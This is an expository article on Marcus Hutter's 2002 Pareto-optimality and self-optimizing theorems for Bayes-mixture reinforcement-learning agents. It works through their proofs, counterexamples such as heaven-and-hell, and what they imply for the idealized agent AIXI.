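# Hutter's 2002 optimality theorems for Bayes-mixture agents, and what they show about AIXI

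## The problem before 2002: acting well in an unknown environment

In 2002 Marcus Hutter, then at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, proved two theorems about an agent that must act in an unknown environment. The agent has a list of possible environments, gives each a prior weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under the weighted average of the list. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, his paper for the COLT conference on learning theory, shows that no other policy does at least as well in every environment on the list and better in one. It also shows that over long lifetimes the agent's average reward approaches the best possible in every environment on the list, provided that some policy can achieve this.

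In 2000 Hutter proposed AIXI, an agent whose mixture includes every computable environment, and argued that it was the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. He had no general theorem to support this claim, and the most obvious candidate for one turned out to be false.

### Agent, environment and value

At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The sets of possible actions and percepts are finite. The history $h_{<t} = a_1e_1\ldots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$ is everything that has happened before step $t$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks the next action based on the history. An environment $\nu$ is a rule that gives the probability $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$ of each possible next percept, given the history and the latest action. Multiplying these probabilities over $m$ steps gives $\nu(e_{1:m}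 \,\|\, a_{1:m})$, the probability of the percepts $e_1,\ldots,e_m$ if the agent takes the actions $a_1,\ldots,a_m$.

This setting is much more general than is usual in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards. Most of that field assumes a Markov decision process, where the next percept depends only on the last observation and action, so an agent can return to a situation and gather statistics about it. Hutter wanted to cover agents that receive input from something like a video camera, which would hardly ever produce the same input twice. In his setting, a percept may depend on anything in the past, and a complete history never recurs. Mazes, card games and chess against a fixed opponent all fit this setting.

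The value of a policy in an environment is its expected total reward over a lifetime of $m$ steps:

$$V_\nu^\pi = \sum_{e_{1:m}} (r_1 + \cdots + r_m)\,\nu(e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m}), \qquad a_t = \pi(h_{<t}).$$

If the agent knows the true environment $\mu$, the best achievable value is

$$V_\mu^* = \max_{a_1}\sum_{e_1}\max_{a_2}\sum_{e_2}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}(r_1+\cdots+r_m)\,\mu(e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m}).$$

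We evaluate this from the inside out. We first find the best last action for every history that could precede it. We then average the resulting values over the percepts that could have led there, find the best action one step earlier, and continue in this way back to the start. The optimal policy $\pi_\mu$ takes the maximizing action at each history it reaches.

The alternation of maximizing and averaging matters because later actions can respond to earlier percepts. Suppose an agent lives for two steps, its first percept shows the face of a fair coin, and its second action earns a reward of 1 if it names that face. With the alternating order, the value is 1. Moving both maximizations to the front would force the agent to guess before it saw the coin, and the value would drop to 1/2. Looking ahead also matters, because an agent that cared only about its next reward would play chess badly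 if the reward came at the end of the game.

A fixed lifetime $m$ is awkward when nobody knows how long the agent will run, but letting $m$ grow to infinity can produce a very bad policy. Hutter's technical report of April 2000, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, describes an environment where an agent must first idle for about $\sqrt{l}$ steps to earn $l$ rewards in a row. If the lifetime is finite, the optimal policy idles for a while and then collects the rewards, but if it is infinite, idling a bit longer is always better, so the agent idles forever and earns nothing.

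The alternative is to discount, giving each future reward $r_i$ a weight $\gamma_i$ such that the sum $\Gamma_k = \sum_{i\ge k}\gamma_i$ is finite. The value from step $k$ onward is then the expectation of $\frac{1}{\Gamma_k}\sum_{i\ge k}\gamma_i r_i$. The effective horizon is the number of future steps that carry most of the remaining weight. It stays constant under the common geometric discount $\gamma_i = \gamma^i$ and grows with the agent's age under $\gamma_i = 1/i^2$.

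### When the agent does not know the environment

All of this was standard decision theory, and Hutter claimed no novelty for it. The trouble starts when $\mu$ is unknown. Suppose the agent knows only that $\mu$ belongs to a finite or countable class $M$ of environments. It gives each $\nu$ in $M$ a positive prior weight $w_\nu$, with the weights summing to 1, and forms the Bayes mixture

$$\xi(e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m}) = \sum_{\nu\in M} w_\nu\,\nu(e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m}).$$

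Like $\mu$, the mixture $\xi$ assigns probabilities to percepts, so it can replace $\mu$ in the formula for the optimal policy. The result is the Bayes-mixture policy $\pi_\xi$, which has the highest value in $\xi$.

The agent needs no separate learning procedure, because the mixture reweights the environments as percepts arrive. After a history $h$, environment $\nu$ has weight $w_\nu\,\nu(h)/\xi(h)$, where $\nu(h)$ is the probability that $\nu$ gave to the percepts in $h$, so environments that predicted badly lose weight. The maximization accounts for this future reweighting, so the policy will sometimes experiment. Suppose action A always gives a reward of 0.6, while action B always gives 1 in environment $\nu_1$ and 0 in environment $\nu_2$, and each environment has weight 1/2. With one step left, A is better (0.6 against an expected 0.5). With two steps left, trying B first is better,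 because half the time the agent gets 2 in total, and half the time it gets 0, switches to A and gets 0.6, for an average of 1.3 against 1.2 for choosing A twice.

If $\nu_2$ is the true environment, the agent loses 0.6 by experimenting. It loses this amount only once, so its average loss per step shrinks toward zero as its lifetime grows. Much of what follows depends on whether the average loss from mistakes also shrinks toward zero.

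### The universal prior and AIXI

Which environments should go into $M$, and with what weights? Hutter's answer came from Ray Solomonoff's work of the 1960s on predicting sequences. Include every environment whose probabilities a computer program can compute, or at least approximate from below (the "semicomputable" ones), and give simple environments more weight. Simplicity here means Kolmogorov complexity: $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $\nu$ on a fixed universal Turing machine, the reference computer. The universal prior sets

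$$w_\nu \approx 2^{-K(\nu)},$$

so ten extra bits of program cost an environment a factor of about a thousand. AIXI is the Bayes-mixture policy for this class and this prior. (The name is "AI" plus the letter $\xi$. Some programs stop producing percepts, so probabilities in this mixture can add up to less than 1. For most purposes this is a technicality.)

Nobody can run AIXI, since no algorithm computes $\xi$ exactly. Hutter offered it as a definition of what an ideal agent would do given unlimited computation. He thought it had no important parameters apart from the horizon. The weights do depend on the choice of universal Turing machine, but in 2000 he considered that dependence slight. Leike and Hutter (2015) overturned that view in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*.

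### Why prediction was a misleading guide

Hutter's confidence came largely from prediction, where the same method works extremely well. A predictor watches a sequence that it cannot influence and guesses each next symbol. Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* gives the central result for any countable class. Summed over all time, the expected squared differences between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones total at most $\ln(1/w_\mu)$. With the universal prior, this bound is about $K(\mu)\ln 2$, which is finite and depends only on the complexity of the source.

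The proof uses the fact that the mixture is a sum of positive terms, one of which is $w_\mu\mu$, so $\xi \ge w_\mu\mu$ on every sequence. The logarithm of $\mu/\xi$ for a whole sequence therefore never exceeds $\ln(1/w_\mu)$. This logarithm splits into one term per symbol, and the expectation of each term is at least the expected squared difference at that symbol. The expected squared differences therefore sum to at most $\ln(1/w_\mu)$, a bound that infinitely many large prediction failures would exceed.

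A bound on actual mistakes follows. If $E_\mu$ is the expected number of errors of a predictor that knows $\mu$, and $E_\xi$ that of the predictor based on the mixture, then

$$E_\xi - E_\mu \le H + \sqrt{4E_\mu H + H^2}, \qquad H \approx K(\mu)\ln 2.$$

For a source with a 1,000-bit program, $H$ is about 693 (ignoring an additive constant). The mixture predictor then makes at most about 1,400 errors in total if the informed predictor makes none, and at most about 53,000 more errors than the informed predictor if the informed predictor makes a million. Hutter regarded sequence prediction as essentially solved, leaving aside computation, and bounds like these make it hard to disagree.

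For agents, too, the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities along the history that actually unfolds, by nearly the same proof. But an agent comparing two actions needs to know what would follow from both, and it only sees what follows from the one it takes. Hutter's shorter report of December 2000, *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, acknowledges that convergence on the actual history does not guarantee that AIXI's actions converge to those of the informed agent. He still hoped that they would, since a similar gap in prediction had not prevented good error bounds.

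### Heaven or hell

The natural analogue of the prediction bound would be a single policy $\pi$, chosen without knowledge of $\mu$, whose value is nearly optimal everywhere:

$$V_\mu^\pi \ge V_\mu^* - o(m) \quad \text{for every } \mu \text{ in } M,$$

where $o(m)$ stands for a loss that grows more slowly than the lifetime. Hutter's April 2000 report refutes this with a class of just two environments, $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$. There are two actions, 0 and 1. In $\mu_0$, taking action 0 at the first step leads to heaven, with reward 1 at every step from then on, and taking action 1 leads to hell, with reward 0 forever. In $\mu_1$ the two are swapped. Nothing the agent does after the first step makes any difference.

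An agent that knows its environment gets $m$ in either one. An agent that doesn't know must still pick a first action, and whichever it picks, its value is $m$ in one environment and 0 in the other. If it randomizes, taking action 1 with probability $p$, its value is $pm$ in $\mu_1$ and $(1-p)m$ in $\mu_0$, so in one of the two it loses at least half of the available reward.

Learning does not help here either. The agent can identify its environment exactly from the first reward, and its predictions are perfect from then on, but they cannot undo a wrong choice. That choice loses all future reward, whereas a wrong choice between actions A and B lost 0.6 only once. Both environments have very short programs, so no small bound in terms of $K(\mu)$ can hold for AIXI or any other agent.

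An agent can also make many errors even when it can recover from each one. In a second example, which *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) calls OnlyOne, one action out of a large number $N$ always earns reward 1 and all the others earn 0. Each failure rules out only one candidate, so for every policy there is some environment in the class where it fails at least $N-1$ times. Specifying the right action takes about $\log_2 N$ bits, so the number of errors is roughly $2^{K(\mu)}$. Twenty bits of complexity can thus mean a million errors, where the prediction bound for a deterministic source would allow about 28 (again up to constants). An exponential bound is too weak to be useful within the lifetime of any interesting agent.

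### What Hutter claimed anyway

The only bound Hutter proved for AIXI in 2000 was of this exponential kind. He had AIXI predict a computable binary sequence, with a reward of 1 for each correct bit, and let it look only one step ahead. He showed that every wrong guess lowers the mixture probability of the history by at least a fixed amount of about $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the complexity of the sequence. That probability starts at 1 and cannot fall below 0, so AIXI makes at most about $2^K$ errors. This bound is weak, since Solomonoff's predictor makes a number of errors proportional to $K$ on the same task. Hutter suspected that AIXI does as well, but said he had only weak arguments for this.

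Hutter also tried a gentler standard. At each step of AIXI's own history, it counts an error if the informed agent, starting from that point, would have acted differently. The wrong turn into hell then counts as one error rather than $m$ lost rewards, which Hutter thought fairer to an agent that had no way of knowing better. He claimed, without proof, that AIXI's fraction of errors tends to zero in every environment "of relevance", a loose qualifier that could exclude many environments.

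Hutter still claimed that "we expect AIξ to be universally optimal", meaning that no other program learns or solves problems in significantly fewer steps of interaction. To support this, he ordered policies by intelligence, ranking one policy at least as high as another if its expected reward under $\xi$ is at least as high after every history. AIXI ranks highest, but only because it is defined to maximize that expected reward. The ordering therefore supports his claim only if reward under $\xi$ is the right measure, which Hutter said he believed but had not shown. He also acknowledged a deeper difficulty. He wrote that "we cannot have a proof if we don't know what to prove", and nobody could say what a universally optimal agent should be expected to achieve.

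In the 2002 paper, Hutter avoids this difficulty by aiming for a weaker result. He takes an arbitrary class $M$ with arbitrary positive weights, of which AIXI's is one example, and compares the Bayes-mixture policy $\pi_\xi$ with other policies on the same class. As he put it in the 2003 article, one cannot blame the mixture agent for failing at a task that no policy can solve. Instead of seeking a general bound, he asks whether any policy beats $\pi_\xi$ across the whole class, and how close $V_\mu^{\pi_\xi}$, the reward the agent actually gets, comes to the informed optimum $V_\mu^*$. In the heaven and hell example, the gap between the two values is at least $m/2$ in at least one of the two environments, so any general guarantee of closeness needs a condition on $M$.

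## The 2002 theorems and their proofs

Hutter's proofs of Pareto optimality and of the self-optimizing theorem both rely on one fact. If we fix a policy $\pi$, its value in the mixture is the weighted sum of its values in the individual environments:

$$V_\xi^\pi = \sum_{\nu\in M} w_\nu V_\nu^\pi.$$

A fixed policy's value in the mixture is the weighted sum of its values in the individual environments, a property Hutter calls linearity. The policy determines the action after each history, so its value is the sum, over all possible percept sequences, of total reward times probability. The mixture's probability for a sequence is the weighted sum of the environments' probabilities, so grouping the terms by environment gives the result.

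The best achievable value is not linear, because an informed agent can use a different policy in each environment, while the mixture agent needs one policy for all of them:

$$V_\xi^* = \sum_{\nu\in M} w_\nu V_\nu^{\pi_\xi} \le \sum_{\nu\in M} w_\nu V_\nu^*.$$

In the earlier example, action A always gives a reward of 0.6, while action B always gives 1 in $\nu_1$ and 0 in $\nu_2$. Over two steps, an agent that knows the environment gets 2 in $\nu_1$ and 1.2 in $\nu_2$, which averages to 1.6 with equal weights. The mixture policy averages 1.3. It falls 0.3 short because it doesn't know the environment and so gets 0.6 less in $\nu_2$, which has weight 1/2.

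### Pareto optimality

The first theorem is that $\pi_\xi$ is Pareto-optimal for every class $M$ and every choice of positive weights. Suppose it weren't. Then some policy $\pi$ would do at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, so

$$V_\xi^\pi = \sum_{\nu\in M} w_\nu V_\nu^\pi > \sum_{\nu\in M} w_\nu V_\nu^{\pi_\xi} = V_\xi^{\pi_\xi}.$$

But $\pi_\xi$ has the highest value in $\xi$ by definition, which is a contradiction.

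The strict inequality in the middle requires positive weights. Suppose $\nu_1$ gives the same reward whatever the agent does, $\nu_2$ gives reward 1 for action A and 0 for action B, and $\nu_2$ has weight zero. Every policy then maximizes value in the mixture, including the one that always takes B, even though always taking A is as good in $\nu_1$ and better in $\nu_2$. This can't happen if $\nu_2$ has positive weight. The proof assumes nothing else about the class, so environments may contain traps and may depend on the whole history in any way.

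Statisticians knew this argument long before 2002. In statistical decision theory, a decision rule chooses an estimate or other conclusion from data, and its expected loss depends on an unknown parameter. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well for every value of the parameter and better for at least one. A Bayes rule minimizes the expected loss averaged over a prior. If we replace "parameter" with "environment" and "negative loss" with "value", admissibility becomes Pareto optimality and the Bayes rule becomes the Bayes-mixture policy. The proof that a Bayes rule with a positive prior is admissible uses the same contradiction, and is short enough that Rougier set it as a ten-mark question for University of Bristol students in *HW4, Theory of Inference 2016/7*. Unlike a statistician, Hutter's agent influences its data through its actions, but the same argument applies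 because linearity still holds.

The older theory also has a converse, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald. *Statistical Decision Theory* (Rougier, 2017) presents it as the result that if the parameter has finitely many possible values, every admissible rule is a Bayes rule for some positive prior. For an agent with a finite class and a fixed lifetime, and with randomized policies allowed, the Pareto-optimal policies are therefore exactly those that are best under some choice of positive weights. Pareto optimality can't help anyone choose the weights, because every choice produces a Pareto-optimal policy and the criterion doesn't rank these policies.

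### Balanced Pareto optimality

Hutter regarded Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an optimal agent, and wanted something more demanding. A rival that did much better in many environments and slightly worse in a few would not count against Pareto optimality, though in practice we might well prefer it. His next theorem addresses such trade-offs. It establishes that $\pi_\xi$ is balanced Pareto-optimal, meaning that for every policy $\pi$,

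$$\sum_{\nu\in M} w_\nu\left(V_\nu^{\pi_\xi} - V_\nu^\pi\right) \ge 0.$$

The left side equals $V_\xi^{\pi_\xi} - V_\xi^\pi$ by linearity, so the theorem restates the definition of $\pi_\xi$ as the policy with the highest value in the mixture.

Rewriting the definition this way does give a useful bound on trade-offs. Suppose a rival does worse than $\pi_\xi$ only in environment $\lambda$, where it loses $L$. Its gain in any other environment $\eta$ is then at most

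$$\frac{w_\lambda}{w_\eta}\,L.$$

With weights 0.8 and 0.2, a rival that loses 1 unit in the first environment can gain at most 4 in the second, since 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4. A rival that loses 1 unit in the second can gain at most 0.25 in the first. If a rival loses in several environments, but at most $L$ in each, its gain in $\eta$ is at most $L/w_\eta$.

Under the universal prior, the ratio of weights is about $2^{K(\eta)-K(\lambda)}$. A rival that loses 1 unit in an environment with a 20-bit program can gain at most about a thousandth of a unit in one with a 10-bit program. If it instead loses 1 unit in the 10-bit environment, the bound allows it to gain up to about a thousand units in the 20-bit one. The mixture policy is therefore hard to improve on in simple environments, but the bound allows much larger improvements in complex ones.

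The heaven and hell example shows the role of the weights. Suppose $\mu_0$, where action 0 leads to heaven, has weight 0.7, $\mu_1$ has weight 0.3, and the agent lives for 10 steps.

| Policy | Value in $\mu_0$ | Value in $\mu_1$ | Value in the mixture |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Action 0 first (the mixture policy) | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Action 1 first | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Toss a fair coin | 5 | 5 | 5 |

All three policies are Pareto-optimal, because switching between any two raises reward in one environment and lowers it in the other. Only the mixture policy is balanced Pareto-optimal, and it earns nothing in $\mu_1$. If we swap the weights, the policy that starts with action 1 becomes the mixture policy, with a mixture value of 7. Neither form of Pareto optimality measures how well an agent does in its actual environment.

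Pareto optimality can exclude policies in this example. If we add a third action that leads to hell in both environments, a policy that takes it first earns 0 in both, and all three policies in the table beat it. This depends on the class being small. Leike and Hutter later proved that the criterion excludes no policy in the class of all computable environments.

Balanced Pareto optimality holds by definition, which could be seen as a weakness. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter suggests that one could regard AIXI as "optimal by construction", and points out that this is common elsewhere. For example, in a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among levers that pay out with unknown probabilities. The traditional Bayesian approach puts a uniform prior on those probabilities and maximizes expected reward, and many people call the resulting policy optimal without a further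 theorem. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) takes the same view of AIXI, which achieves the highest prior-weighted reward, and calls this "the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal". This view seems reasonable if we already accept the prior, but it gives no reason to accept it, and someone with different weights could say the same about a different agent.

### When the mixture policy learns to act optimally

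Hutter's main new result compares the agent with one that knows $\mu$. He borrowed the term "self-optimizing" from the literature on adaptive control, which studies controllers that adjust to systems with unknown properties. With a fixed lifetime $m$, policies $\pi_m$ are self-optimizing if their average reward per step approaches the best possible in every environment of the class:

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(V_\nu^* - V_\nu^{\pi_m}\right) \to 0 \quad\text{as } m\to\infty, \text{ for every } \nu \text{ in } M.$$

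The optimal average need not converge, as long as the gap closes. In the example with actions A and B, an agent can close the gap by trying B once and then repeating the better action. It loses at most 0.6 in total, so its average loss is at most $0.6/m$. No policy can close the gap in the heaven and hell example.

The theorem follows from a lemma about shortfalls, where a policy's shortfall in an environment is the difference between the best possible value there and its own. For any policy $\pi$ and any $\mu$ in $M$,

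$$V_\mu^* - V_\mu^{\pi_\xi} \le \frac{1}{w_\mu}\sum_{\nu\in M} w_\nu\left(V_\nu^* - V_\nu^\pi\right).$$

In words, the mixture policy's shortfall in the true environment is at most $1/w_\mu$ times the weighted average shortfall of any other policy we care to name. The proof is a chain of two inequalities:

$$w_\mu\left(V_\mu^* - V_\mu^{\pi_\xi}\right) \le \sum_{\nu\in M} w_\nu\left(V_\nu^* - V_\nu^{\pi_\xi}\right) \le \sum_{\nu\in M} w_\nu\left(V_\nu^* - V_\nu^\pi\right).$$

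The first inequality holds because shortfalls are never negative, so adding those from the other environments can only increase the total. For the second, the middle sum equals $\sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^*$ minus $V_\xi^{\pi_\xi}$ by linearity. Replacing $\pi_\xi$ with $\pi$ does not change the first term and cannot increase the subtracted value, so the difference cannot shrink. Dividing by $w_\mu$ gives the lemma.

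In the example with actions A and B, the policy that tries B once has shortfall 0 in $\nu_1$ and 0.6 in $\nu_2$, for a weighted average of 0.3. Dividing by each environment's weight of 1/2 shows that the mixture policy's shortfall is at most 0.6 in either one, whatever the lifetime. Over 1,000 steps, it loses at most 0.0006 per step on average. In the heaven-and-hell example, even the best comparison policy has a weighted shortfall of 3. Dividing by the weight 0.3 of $\mu_1$ gives a bound of 10, which is the whole lifetime's reward, so the bound is true but uninformative.

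Now suppose that some self-optimizing policies $\pi_m$ exist. Apply the lemma with $\pi_m$ as the comparison, and divide by $m$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(V_\mu^* - V_\mu^{\pi_\xi}\right) \le \frac{1}{w_\mu}\sum_{\nu\in M} w_\nu\,\frac{1}{m}\left(V_\nu^* - V_\nu^{\pi_m}\right).$$

Each term on the right goes to zero. If $M$ is finite, the sum does too. If $M$ is infinite, the terms for some environments may take far longer to shrink than others, so we bound the sum in two parts. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, we can set aside a tail of environments whose weights add up to at most $\varepsilon$. Average shortfalls never exceed 1, so the tail contributes at most $\varepsilon$. Only finitely many environments remain, and once $m$ is large enough, the average shortfall in each of them is below $\varepsilon$. The whole sum is then at most $2\varepsilon$. Since $\varepsilon$ can be as small as we like, the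 sum goes to zero.

So if any policy is self-optimizing in the class, the mixture policy is too. The agent doesn't need to know or compute the comparison policy, which appears only in the proof. The condition is necessary, since $\pi_\xi$ cannot be self-optimizing in a class where no policy is. Hutter calls the theorem beautiful for this reason. To show that the complicated Bayesian agent is self-optimizing, one only has to find some policy that is, however crude. Hutter mainly applies the theorem to ergodic Markov decision processes, where a policy that first explores at random is good enough.

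The condition fails for AIXI because its class includes both heaven and hell environments. No agent, including AIXI, is self-optimizing over all computable environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) lists self-optimization among the optimality results that AIXI satisfies as a Bayes-mixture agent, which is correct only if it refers to the conditional theorem.

The factor $1/w_\mu$ also weakens the theorem's guarantee about the speed of convergence. If the comparison policy's total shortfall is at most $\Delta(m)$ in every environment, the mixture policy's is at most $\Delta(m)/w_\mu$. Hutter describes this as the same guarantee up to a constant factor, but under a universal prior the constant is about $2^{K(\mu)}$, or roughly a million for an environment with a 20-bit program. The corresponding bound for prediction grows with $\ln(1/w_\mu)$, which is about 14 in the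 same case.

The true loss can be much smaller than the bound. In the OnlyOne example with 100 actions and equal weights, trying the actions in order produces 49.5 errors on average, so the lemma's bound for the mixture policy is 4,950 errors. The policy makes at most 99, because it never repeats an action that has failed.

A more basic weakness, which Hutter acknowledges, is that the policy $\pi_\xi$ maximizes total reward over a particular lifetime $m$, so changing $m$ can change the policy from the first step. In the example with actions A and B, the mixture policy takes A if the lifetime is one step and starts with B if it is two. The theorem therefore compares a series of different agents, one for each lifetime, and shows that those with long enough lifetimes have nearly optimal averages. It does not show that a single agent improves as it ages. An agent built to live for 1,000 steps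 has no step 1,001, so one cannot take a limit over its age. Hutter notes that trying to fix this by moving the horizon as the agent ages, for instance by planning at step $k$ as far as step $k^2$, can produce very poor performance.

### One policy for an endless life

Discounting removes the fixed lifetime. The value $V_\nu^\pi(h_{<k})$ is now the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ from step $k$ onward, after the history $h_{<k}$, divided by the remaining weight $\Gamma_k$ to keep it between 0 and 1. Without the division, every policy's value would shrink to zero in every environment as $k$ grew, and all policies would look equally good in the limit. The division does not affect which policy is best, and an optimal plan made at one step remains optimal later. A single policy $\pi_\xi$ therefore maximizes the discounted value in the mixture at every step, and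 we can ask how well it does as $k$ goes to infinity.

The earlier results carry over once we replace the prior weights with the posterior weights $w_\nu(h) = w_\nu\,\nu(h)/\xi(h)$. The value of a policy in the mixture after history $h$ is the sum of its values in the environments, weighted by $w_\nu(h)$. The same contradiction as before then shows that $\pi_\xi$ is Pareto-optimal after every history, counting only what it can still earn. The lemma becomes

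$$V_\mu^*(h_{<k}) - V_\mu^{\pi_\xi}(h_{<k}) \le \frac{1}{w_\mu(h_{<k})}\sum_{\nu\in M} w_\nu(h_{<k})\left(V_\nu^*(h_{<k}) - V_\nu^{\pi_k}(h_{<k})\right).$$

The final theorem assumes that there are comparison policies $\pi_1,\pi_2,\ldots$ such that, for every $\nu$ in $M$, the shortfall of $\pi_k$ from step $k$ onward goes to zero with probability one. It concludes that the shortfall of $\pi_\xi$ in the true environment also goes to zero with probability one. The comparison policies may be randomized, and there may be a different one for each step, but the conclusion concerns one deterministic policy. (The condition has to hold on the histories that $\pi_\xi$ itself produces, which turned out to matter a great deal.)

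The proof is harder here because the factor $1/w_\mu(h_{<k})$ changes with each percept, whereas $1/w_\mu$ was constant in the version with a fixed lifetime. If the weight of the true environment approached zero, this factor could grow without limit and make the bound useless. When the true environment is deterministic, its weight never falls, because it gives probability 1 to every percept that occurs. When it is random, an unlikely run of percepts can lower its weight. Suppose the true environment is a fair coin, the only alternative is a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and both start with weight 1/2. After ten heads in a row, the fair coin's weight has dropped to about 0.14.

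Hutter shows that such bad luck cannot go on forever. Consider the ratio

$$z_k = \frac{\xi(h_{1:k})}{\mu(h_{1:k})} = \frac{w_\mu}{w_\mu(h_{1:k})},$$

which is large exactly when the weight of the truth is small. We can think of $z_k$ as the fortune of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets against the true environment. When percept $e$ arrives, the fortune is multiplied by the probability that $\xi$ gave to $e$, divided by the probability that $\mu$ gave to it. If percepts really come from $\mu$, the expected multiplier is

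$$\sum_{e:\,\mu(e)>0}\mu(e)\,\frac{\xi(e)}{\mu(e)} = \sum_{e:\,\mu(e)>0}\xi(e) \le 1,$$

where $\mu(e)$ and $\xi(e)$ are the probabilities of $e$ given the history and the latest action. The game is at best fair, so on average the gambler never gains.

A supermartingale is a process whose expected next value is never higher than its present value. Joseph Doob's convergence theorem implies that a supermartingale that cannot go below zero converges to a finite limit with probability one. Intuitively, if the gambler's fortune kept swinging between a low level and a high one, somebody could expect to profit by buying a share in it when it was low and selling when it was high, which is impossible in a game with no expected gain. The fortune also has probability zero of growing to infinity, because its expected value never exceeds 1.

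Since $z_k$ stays finite, the weight of the truth stays above some positive level. A gambler who starts with 1 unit in such a game has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, so with probability at least 99%, the weight of the truth never falls below a hundredth of its prior value. For a finite class, the comparison policies' shortfalls all go to zero and the factor in front of them stays bounded, which completes the proof.

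For an infinite class, Hutter reuses the tail argument from the average-reward theorem. That argument assumed fixed weights, but here posterior weight could in principle keep shifting to environments further down the list, where the comparison policy is still doing badly. The gambling argument solves this problem too, because the total weight of the tail divided by the weight of the true environment is also a supermartingale. If this ratio starts out tiny, it has only a tiny chance of ever becoming large.

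The proof does not require the weight of the true environment to approach 1. If two environments differ only in the results of actions the agent never takes, their relative weights never change. The agent may therefore never learn which environment it is in, but under the theorem's condition its value still converges to the best possible.

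## 2002 to 2026: where an agent can learn to act optimally

Hutter's self-optimizing theorem requires a class of environments where some policy is self-optimizing. His 2002 paper uses ergodic Markov decision processes, in which each percept acts as a state and some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability one. This rules out traps, because such a policy must be able to leave every state.

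For a lifetime of $m$ steps, Hutter sketches a crude comparison policy. It acts at random for the first $k_0$ steps, estimates the transition probabilities from the observed frequencies, and then acts as would be optimal if those estimates were exact. The random phase lowers average reward by at most $k_0/m$. The estimates are off by about $k_0^{-1/2}$, which lowers average reward by a similar amount. A longer random phase increases the first loss and reduces the second, and the two balance at $k_0 = m^{2/3}$, where both are about $m^{-1/3}$. In a lifetime of a million steps, the policy explores for 10,000 steps and each loss is about 0.01 per step, up to constants.

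Those constants can be enormous. Hutter's argument guarantees only that random actions reach a given state within $S-1$ steps with probability at least $(T_{\min}/A)^{S-1}$, where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ is the number of actions and $T_{\min}$ is the smallest nonzero transition probability. With 10 states, 2 actions and $T_{\min} = 0.1$, the bound is about $2\times10^{-12}$. The actual probability is far higher in most environments, and Hutter didn't try to optimize the policy.

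It follows that the mixture policy is self-optimizing for any finite or countable class of ergodic Markov decision processes. If the class is finite, the rate $m^{-1/3}$ also holds for the mixture policy, multiplied by $1/w_\mu$. For example, if the comparison policy loses at most $m^{-1/3}$ per step in every environment, and the true environment has weight $w_\mu = 0.01$, the bound for the mixture policy is $100\,m^{-1/3}$. At a million steps this bound is 1, which is trivial because rewards never exceed 1. It reaches 0.01 only at $10^{12}$ steps. In an infinite class, the constants may grow without limit across environments, so the theorem gives convergence but no rate.

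This result is about an agent that considers only ergodic Markov decision processes. It doesn't cover AIXI, even when the true environment is ergodic, because AIXI considers every computable environment.

### Why the horizon has to grow

With discounting, Hutter adds the condition that $\gamma_{k+1}/\gamma_k \to 1$, which makes the effective horizon grow without limit. The comparison policy for step $k$ ignores all earlier history, explores for a while and then exploits. It is nearly optimal only if the exploration takes up a vanishing share of the remaining discounted weight. Under $\gamma_k = 1/k^2$, the remaining weight at step $k$ is about $1/k$, so 1,000 exploratory steps starting at step one million use up about 0.1% of it. Under the geometric discount $\gamma_k = 0.99^k$, 100 exploratory steps use up 63% of it, whenever they start.

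The example with action A (always 0.6) and action B (1 in $\nu_1$, 0 in $\nu_2$) shows that the problem is real and not just a gap in the proof. Suppose the agent gives $\nu_1$ a weight of 0.01 and discounts geometrically with $\gamma = 0.9$. Trying B once and then taking the better action is worth $0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.9 \times 0.6 \approx 0.545$, which is less than the 0.6 from always taking A. The agent learns nothing from taking A, so it faces the same choice at every step and never tries B. If $\nu_1$ is the true environment, it loses 0.4 per step forever. Under $\gamma_k = 1/k^2$, the reward risked in one trial shrinks relative to the future reward as the agent ages, and the mixture policy tries B after about 300 steps.

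### Which histories the condition is about

The same example helps explain the theorem's condition, whose wording Leike (2016) describes in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* as a source of great confusion. A policy that tries B at the first step and then repeats the better action is optimal on its own histories in both environments from the second step onward, even with geometric discounting. Although such a policy exists, the mixture policy may not become optimal because, as we have just seen, it may never try B.

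The theorem still holds because its condition concerns the histories the mixture agent encounters. After a long run of A, a policy that now tries B loses 0.06 in $\nu_2$, and a policy that never tries it loses 0.4 in $\nu_1$. Delaying the trial or randomizing reduces one loss by increasing the other. No sequence of policies approaches the optimum in both environments on these histories, so the condition fails.

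Leike's restatement makes this explicit by separating the policy that produces the history from the policies that we evaluate on it. Let $\pi$ be the policy that produces the history in the true environment $\mu$. Suppose there are policies $\pi_1, \pi_2, \ldots$ such that, for every $\nu$ in $M$,

$$V_\nu^*(h_{<k}) - V_\nu^{\pi_k}(h_{<k}) \to 0$$

with probability one when $\pi$ interacts with $\mu$. Then the shortfall of $\pi_\xi$ in $\mu$ also goes to zero on those histories. To learn anything about the mixture agent's own life, we have to set $\pi = \pi_\xi$. If some other policy does the exploring, the theorem only shows that the mixture policy would act nearly optimally if it took over.

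Hutter's paper notes that the conclusion holds only for action histories that satisfy the condition. Since the mixture agent's own actions are hard to characterize, he recommends proving the condition for all action histories. His exploration policy satisfies it for all of them because the policy ignores the past. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines a self-optimizing policy as one that approaches the optimum on every infinite history. Leike's definition requires this only on histories that $\pi$ and $\mu$ produce together.

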